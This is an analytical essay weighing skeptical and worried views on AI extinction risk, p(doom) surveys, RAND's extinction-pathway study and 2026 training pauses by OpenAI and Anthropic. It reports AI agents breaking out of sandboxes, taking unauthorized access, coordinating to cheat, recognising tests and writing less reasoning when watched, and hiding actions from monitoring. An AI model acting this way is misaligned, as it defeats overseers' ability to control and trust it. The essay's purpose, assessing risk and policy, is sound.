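Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that more research could show whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think more observation is unlikely to settle the chance of a nuclear war.

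The AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a global pandemic because it depended on assumptions that were still unproven. Uncertainty about whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, calling a risk "speculative" is an argument for more research, which they support. It is an argument against restraint only when combined with their claims about the downsides of restraint.

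Narayanan and Kapoor most oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing models. They expect it to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would also do harm. A few companies would dominate, and a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, just as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would have less chance to study the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This last objection applies to governments and has much less force against a company that chooses to stop.

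Their alternative is *resilience*, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. It includes preparing before harm occurs and limiting the damage afterwards. They sort the measures into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | Effect if AI turns out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society | Protect the free press and fair labor markets | Still useful |
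| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on risks, require transparency, hire experts into government | Still useful |
| Prepare for specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor address policymakers, but their advice has fairly clear implications for a company. It would disclose what it knows about its models' risks, report failures and protect employees who raise concerns. It would also restrict what its systems can reach, monitor them, and help defenders use AI. None of this requires it to stop training more capable models. The fourth group might lead it to publish some of these models, though they recommend caution here and readiness to change course.

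The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls the two men "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Its main objection is to the last row. It asks whether a government that suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. Governments might find it similarly hard to respond to an emergency in a world full of powerful models that nobody oversees. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government could still contact the various regulators and suppliers. The disagreement is sharpest over open models, because a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it.

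### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A different objection is that even discussing the scenario does harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. They wrote that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can consider only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, biased decisions, manipulation and the effect of AI on workers. They argued that work on extinction could hamper work on present harms, but not the reverse.

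Richards and colleagues compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. This is a good reply to someone who relies on a tiny probability, but Irving's range starts at 10%. They also asked why researchers who believed in the danger didn't want to stop all AI research, and suspected that at some level these researchers considered extinction remote. That inference had become much weaker by 2026, when some researchers did want to stop and others, by Coxon's account, kept building despite their fear.

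Richards and colleagues' better argument is that a superintelligence would have reason to keep humans alive, because AI systems depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs. That would change only after someone had automated mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants. Each step would be a visible "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. But as Yudkowsky has argued, a machine could wait until this automation was complete, and companies have a commercial reason to take each step. The checkpoints therefore help only if people are willing to stop at one before anything has gone wrong.

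There is little evidence that talk of extinction displaces other work. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft reported over 400 people working on responsible AI, while the group estimated that all companies combined had roughly 125 alignment researchers. The group also said that the overwhelming majority of AI bills in American states concerned ordinary harms. These counts are crude and come from one side of the dispute, but they don't suggest that fear of extinction had crowded out everything else by then.

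Others have made related complaints. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, says that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that a terrifying fantasy may drown out more sober debate, and that slowing AI could deprive humanity of tools against other threats. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. To test whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces other concerns, researchers could follow the same legislatures for several years and see whether those that took up catastrophic risk then did less about privacy, bias and work. This would be a better test than any offered so far.

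### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. In late 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, which has raised $1.03 billion. He told a conference in June that AI needs new paradigms and that much of Silicon Valley is "LLM-pilled", meaning too sure that larger language models will lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His company builds *world models*, which learn from reality and predict what will happen next.

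If LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence may be further away than Amodei thinks. But the extinction argument applies to any superintelligence, however it is built. LeCun hopes his own systems will foresee the results of their actions, make plans, and perhaps reach human intelligence, all abilities the argument assumes a dangerous machine would have. His confidence must therefore rest on something other than his doubts about language models. He has never believed that AI is intrinsically dangerous, according to Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru*, and in May he called it "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient" (Fortune, 2026).

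In remarks that TVW quotes, LeCun calls "capture and centralized control" of AI the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. He wants many open systems so that people can choose among them as they choose among newspapers, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025). In November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated such a ban, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

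A person can fear both centralized control and extinction. LeCun's concern about centralized control is a serious objection to rules that would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few licensed companies. It also applies to a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use, but not to a company that decides not to train the model.

### What the results of 2026 changed

Some skeptical claims look weaker than they did a year earlier. LeCun said in June that AI was not yet a way to generate new knowledge, according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has since released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. If even a small share of the proofs are correct, his statement is out of date. It could still be true of the physical world, where he thinks language models are weakest.

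There is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI research would speed up only gradually. In a report that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* discusses, METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80%. The estimate relies on Anthropic's private data and its own measure of capability. Economists on the other side of the debate find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last, which would tend to slow the process down.

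Narayanan answered a related chart from Anthropic in September by pointing to software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they still need engineers, and he sees no clear improvement for users. He expects AI to take over any work people can specify as a task, while humans keep the work between those tasks. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that automating tasks means automating research, though it doesn't explain METR's estimate.

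The strongest new evidence against the skeptics comes from AI systems acting without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that organizations would give AI power only after it had proved reliable, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test took access that nobody had given them. The two men had also expected misbehavior to bring immediate shutdown and redesign, but OpenAI had resumed testing after earlier signs of trouble. Infobae's *Esto es realmente grave* (2026) describes a second group of OpenAI agents that had been using an abandoned German programming wiki since May to discuss how to cheat. It concludes that the world needs an immediate pause in AI development.

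The same incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position on control, since monitoring that OpenAI had left switched off would have exposed the agents in time. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, a long response published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety researchers who saw a crisis for alignment.

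The argument that adoption will be slow has held up better. Mint contrasts the mathematics with the columnist's bank, which still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer, and reports that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly. That is more reassuring about jobs than about extinction, since a single developer could be enough to cause extinction. The skeptics' point that nobody has demonstrated a path from misbehavior to extinction is more relevant. Nothing the agents took from Hugging Face brought them closer to running a power station or a chip factory without people.

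### Caution for other reasons

People who reject the extinction scenario can still want a company to hold a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Criminals could use the model, and defenders needed time to repair their systems, which is enough to justify the restriction without any claim about superintelligence.

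Resilience seems to allow such a delay, because defenders get the tool first. Withholding the model permanently would be closer to nonproliferation. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, want more than the company's own caution, because they think such technology should not be "governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". LeCun takes the opposite position. Xataka reports that when asked about Anthropic and open models in June, he said that blocking a tool because you think it is too dangerous is medieval obscurantism. Skeptics about extinction therefore disagree about caution.

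Many people who hold this view accept some limits on AI. The critic of "panic" in Persuasion wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Richards and colleagues would keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They would also continue some research on extinction, as long as it doesn't take priority over addressing present harms.

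Narayanan goes further and would regulate development in which AI systems improve themselves in a closed loop. He thinks people can stay in control while they have enough points at which to oversee the work, and that they could lose control in such a loop. He considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training, which MIRI would limit. This brings him close to Amodei, whose speed limit would also put people back into the process between one model and the next. A company that followed Narayanan's advice would keep training better models for as long as its staff could oversee the research. Persuading it to leave the next model unbuilt for decades would still require convincing it that the extinction scenario was likely enough to matter.

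## How likely extinction is, and what the estimates are worth

A *catastrophe probability*, often called p(doom), is an estimate of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). People most often quote 10%, usually as the chance that everyone dies, but the researchers who gave that figure were answering a question that covered more than extinction.

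### Where the 10% comes from

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

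The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less.

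Aaron Scher told TVW that the median view was a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but that figure also covered disempowerment, which people can survive. Extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so if respondents answered consistently, their median for extinction alone would be at most 10% and could be much lower. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, gives a 40% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. He has guessed that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, which would put the chance of extinction at about 10%.

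The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Concern may have risen less than the doubling suggests, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of 2%, but it asked about an "extremely bad" long-run result of human-level AI, such as extinction.

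Some researchers distrust the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics did the same, the median would be too high.

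Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. A tenth of non-respondents would be about 9% of everyone invited to the 2024 round. Even if all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received instead of the 50th. That median would be below 10%, but probably not close to zero.

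Grace also found that in 2023 respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines had the same median answer as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried specialists did not distort the result, but it also suggests that careful study had little effect on the figure. When researchers asked 241 language models the same question, the answers clustered at 10%. This may only mean that 10% has become the conventional answer in the models' training data.

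### Forecasters and safety leaders

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people worked in teams, revised their estimates and wrote out their reasons. Some were experts, and the others were *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions over short periods. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

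Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000. Both groups thought a smaller catastrophe much more likely. The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2.13%, and the experts put it at 12%. The institute asked about a similar death toll again in spring 2026, according to *Bloomberg* on Insider.gr. Those answers aren't estimates of extinction either, since up to nine in ten people could survive.

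Much of the gap between superforecasters and experts seems to have been about timing. Among participants who also answered a follow-up survey, the median estimates of extinction by 2100 in the original tournament were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, about nine times as high. When the follow-up survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. With the same assumption and a deadline of 2200, they were 3% and 7%, so the experts' median was only a little over twice as high. These ratios are rough because only about two dozen experts answered the follow-up survey.

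The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These answers imply that a superforecaster who now expects such AI much sooner should have raised their estimate to several times its original value, but still below 10%.

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters did better only because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their success is weak evidence that they are right about AI.

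People who work on these risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who were attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and not necessarily bad.

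| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2019 | "Extremely bad" result of human-level AI, such as extinction | None | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
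| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

People rarely attend such a summit unless they already think the risks are serious, and this can make a large difference to the estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to come, though the wording and the date also differed.

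### Why the individual figures don't compare

Individuals' estimates differ in the same ways, and news reports often leave out the details. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the article, but its summary uses "this decade", which had just over three years left. If the hazard were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 3.4% by the end of 2029, and 10% by the end of 2029 would mean about 27% over ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki are right that such probabilities mean little without their time span and assumptions.

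*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving estimated the risk at about 50%, with no time limit. The same paper says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could agree with Williams and still give a much lower overall figure.

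Low estimates can also depend on an assumption about policy. Some teams in the 2022 tournament expected little risk partly because they expected effective regulation. As a commenter on Hanania's article pointed out, people can't use such a forecast to argue that regulation is unnecessary. A company also can't use it to justify carrying on as before if the forecaster assumed the company would be careful.

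The estimates also cover different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. Axios lists Dario Amodei's 25% beside Hinton's estimates, but Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, about one eight-thousandth of humanity, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century, which isn't necessarily extinction either.

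Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction specifically at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda and Irving both appear in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and because safety staff were more likely to take part, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews show that some well-placed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

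### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters have no special knowledge of this question and no tested model to base an estimate on. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned. The astronomers who gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth had measured its path and used well-tested laws of motion. Nobody has a record of civilizations that built superintelligence, or an accepted theory of what a superintelligence would do.

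A forecaster's good record on other questions is weaker evidence than it seems that their estimate of extinction is accurate. Hadshar acknowledges little evidence that superforecasters stay accurate on technical subjects, over long periods or about unprecedented events. AI experts know how to build the systems, but not necessarily how governments would respond or whether people could survive an attack.

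Experience is also unlikely to show in time who is right. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, and the median expert gave it 0.02%. Humanity's survival to 2030 would favor the superforecasters over the experts by a factor of only 1.0002. Even ten years of survival would be weak evidence against Hubinger, who thought survival was the more likely outcome.

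Some people try to improve their estimates by dividing the question into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered AI systems that can plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power. As Hadshar summarizes his estimates, he gave a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 and 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to the claim that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use. Finally, he gave 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that do great damage, perhaps over $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so together they give

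0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

The result would be under 1% if each step were half as likely, and about 66% if each had a 90% chance. The method therefore leaves as much room for guesswork as a single estimate does, but it helps people see where they disagree. Amodei and Yudkowsky, for example, would probably argue mostly about the 40%.

Grace accepts that the survey answers are not reliable forecasts, but gives two reasons to collect them. First, they show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Second, decisions about whether to rush or regulate a technology depend on guesses about its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guesses down. She thinks rough estimates from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be in charge.

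Her second reason applies directly to companies. A company that trains its next model because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept, which is itself a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the estimates are poorly founded applies as much to using the superforecasters' 0.38% to justify building as to using 10% to justify a halt.

Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer are sensible whether the risk is high or low. They don't settle whether a company should build its next model, because that depends on the size of the risk. Not building it would be a serious mistake if the risk were tiny, but building it could be a far worse one if the risk were large.

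The estimates are best used as rough indications of how large the risk is. Axios reports that people inside an AI company may say 10% to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and still others said too little was known for an estimate.

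### RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, also doubted that such probabilities were useful for policy. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, instead asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

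The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this using three familiar dangers. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, since some people could survive it.

Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. A 2025 RAND report, quoted in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), adds that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". This could change if countries gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorized access.

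The team considered engineered pathogens a plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

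Deliberate heating was the other plausible route. People could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving toward the poles, but industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and can stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get them produced without international monitors stopping it.

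Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. They thought an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any one of them:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
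- It would have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society collapsed.

The last three are useful as warning signs. Companies can test how well models persuade and deceive people, and governments can track how much of the industry that AI depends on still needs human workers.

The first capability, a wish to cause extinction, doesn't fit the scenario in which the AI is merely indifferent. Vermeer writes that none of the routes could happen by accident. That is convincing for an AI that has to work secretly through human institutions, but less so for one that already runs much of the world's industry. If its factories released the same gases while making something else, the planet would heat just as much. The AI could then cause extinction without wanting to, and it wouldn't have to hide if people could no longer stop it.

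The study also concentrates on dangers that people already understand. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament mentioned others, including tiny autonomous machines, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet. A superintelligence might also invent a method that no RAND team would think of. This criticism is fair but almost impossible to test, and it can become an excuse for never explaining how extinction would happen. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that the usual doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and "don't really hold water".

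RAND's analysis is therefore weaker evidence about superintelligence than about AI systems somewhat more capable than today's. For these less capable systems, it supports a low estimate of extinction risk, because killing everyone would require a long and difficult campaign. It doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to acquire all four capabilities, though Vermeer thinks this could plausibly happen, perhaps without anyone intending it.

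Vermeer nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". The study can't establish this, because whether the benefits are worth the risk depends on how large the risk is.

### How far the decision depends on the estimate

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would remove a tenth of its extinction risk, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of the 62 million deaths that now occur each year. If the risk is *p*, the delay prevents 8 billion × *p* × 0.1 expected deaths from extinction. It also allows 62 million × (1 − *p*) expected deaths from current causes, because superintelligence would prevent those only if it didn't kill everyone.

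| Risk of extinction without the delay | Expected deaths avoided by the delay | Expected deaths caused by the delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 62 million | 61 million more deaths |
| 10% | 80 million | 56 million | 24 million fewer deaths |
| 50% | 400 million | 31 million | 369 million fewer deaths |

The arguments for and against this delay balance at a risk of about 7.2%. The AI Impacts median was below that level in 2023 and above it a year later, so someone who relied on the survey would have switched from opposing the delay to supporting it because of a change that may be little more than rounding. If part of the 10% is for disempowerment without extinction, the survey may not support the delay.

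Other assumptions matter as much as the estimate. The break-even risk falls to about 0.8% if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, and rises to about 44% if a year's delay would remove only a hundredth of the risk. The calculation also counts every death equally and leaves out future generations. Including them would justify delay at a much lower risk. Bostrom's limits differ because he counts years of life instead of deaths.

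Another comment below Hanania's article argues that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for very similar policies, because people should try to make either risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. This is right for easy precautions, such as the monitoring software that OpenAI left off. But for the delay in this example, 2% and 17% lead to opposite decisions.

AI researchers disagree about the pace of development as well as the risk. In the 2024 survey, 34% said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. Someone who puts extinction at 50% could still reject a delay if it would not make AI safer, because the deaths avoided would then be zero in every row of the table.

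## Whether restraint by companies lowers the risk

Restraint lowers the risk of extinction only if AI becomes safer during the delay and rivals don't build the same kind of system anyway. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, which gives a little evidence about the first condition. People still rely mostly on arguments and models to judge the second.

### What the companies stopped, and why

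On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking skill in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

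OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as its reasons. The large run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

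In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope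 in internal tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training on the company's higher-risk environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. The pause followed three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems and a fourth, during a British government test, in which they took unauthorized actions on the internet. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

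In each case the company gave a concrete incident, a measured capability or a failed test as its reason. Neither company's account of its summer pauses mentions extinction. These decisions therefore aren't evidence that a company would stop because of the extinction scenario, when there might be no incident to point to. But the companies were responding partly to models that acted without permission, and a superintelligence that did the same could be far more dangerous.

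The pauses were also partial. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that neither company came close to what campaigners for a pause mean by the word. Each stopped the work it couldn't trust and continued the rest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks pacing should work this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she describes pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length.

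### Whether the pauses made anything safer

Anthropic has published the most useful evidence. It had noticed that models misbehave more after training on tasks that reward cheating or cannot be completed without it. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems, including broken tasks. It returned them to use only after repairing them.

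To find out what such repairs prevent, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grading program. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is fairly strong evidence that cleaning up training environments reduces one kind of misalignment, and a pause gives staff time to do it. The evidence comes from the company's own tests, though, and Anthropic takes the incidents it reported in July as evidence that its process is still imperfect.

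OpenAI's evidence is harder to interpret. The company built a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI says its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But safety testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, 80,000 Hours (2026) reports. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Astra may behave much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or its result may partly reflect a greater ability to recognize tests.

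The September pause led to worthwhile repairs. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

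A short pause can give a company time to fix a leaky container or a faulty training task, but it can do much less about a problem that researchers don't know how to solve. At the rate of progress in safety research used in Gan's model of pacing, a two-week pause would have lowered a 75% risk of catastrophe only to about 73.5%, even if the whole company had stopped.

Safety also continues to cost money after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A company can calculate how much it would save by reducing monitoring, but it can't measure the disaster that monitoring may have prevented.

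### Promises with exits

A company under pressure is more likely to keep its safeguards if it has promised to. Both leading developers have made such promises in writing, but on terms that allow them to back out.

OpenAI can relax its requirements if a less careful competitor releases a high-risk system, and such a release becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If each of five competitors had an independent 20% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

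Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Axios quotes the beginning of its explanation, which concerns what happens when one developer pauses to add safety measures. The promise was weaker than it looked because Anthropic could always revise the policy.

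According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable", and it reports on risks every three to six months. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. When its AI can automate research, the point at which recursive self-improvement becomes a serious concern, the policy commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals, which is a much weaker promise than one to stop.

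Anthropic paused some of its training that summer, even though it had dropped the pledge six months earlier. OpenAI's delay was closer to following a rule, because its framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. A written promise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. A promise matters most when a pause is expensive and nothing has visibly gone wrong, and neither company has yet been in that position.

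### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's explanation reflects the race argument, which Coxon says is why worried employees stay in their jobs. According to this argument, if a careful company stops, its rivals will build the AI almost as soon, and the people who worried most about safety will have no influence over it.

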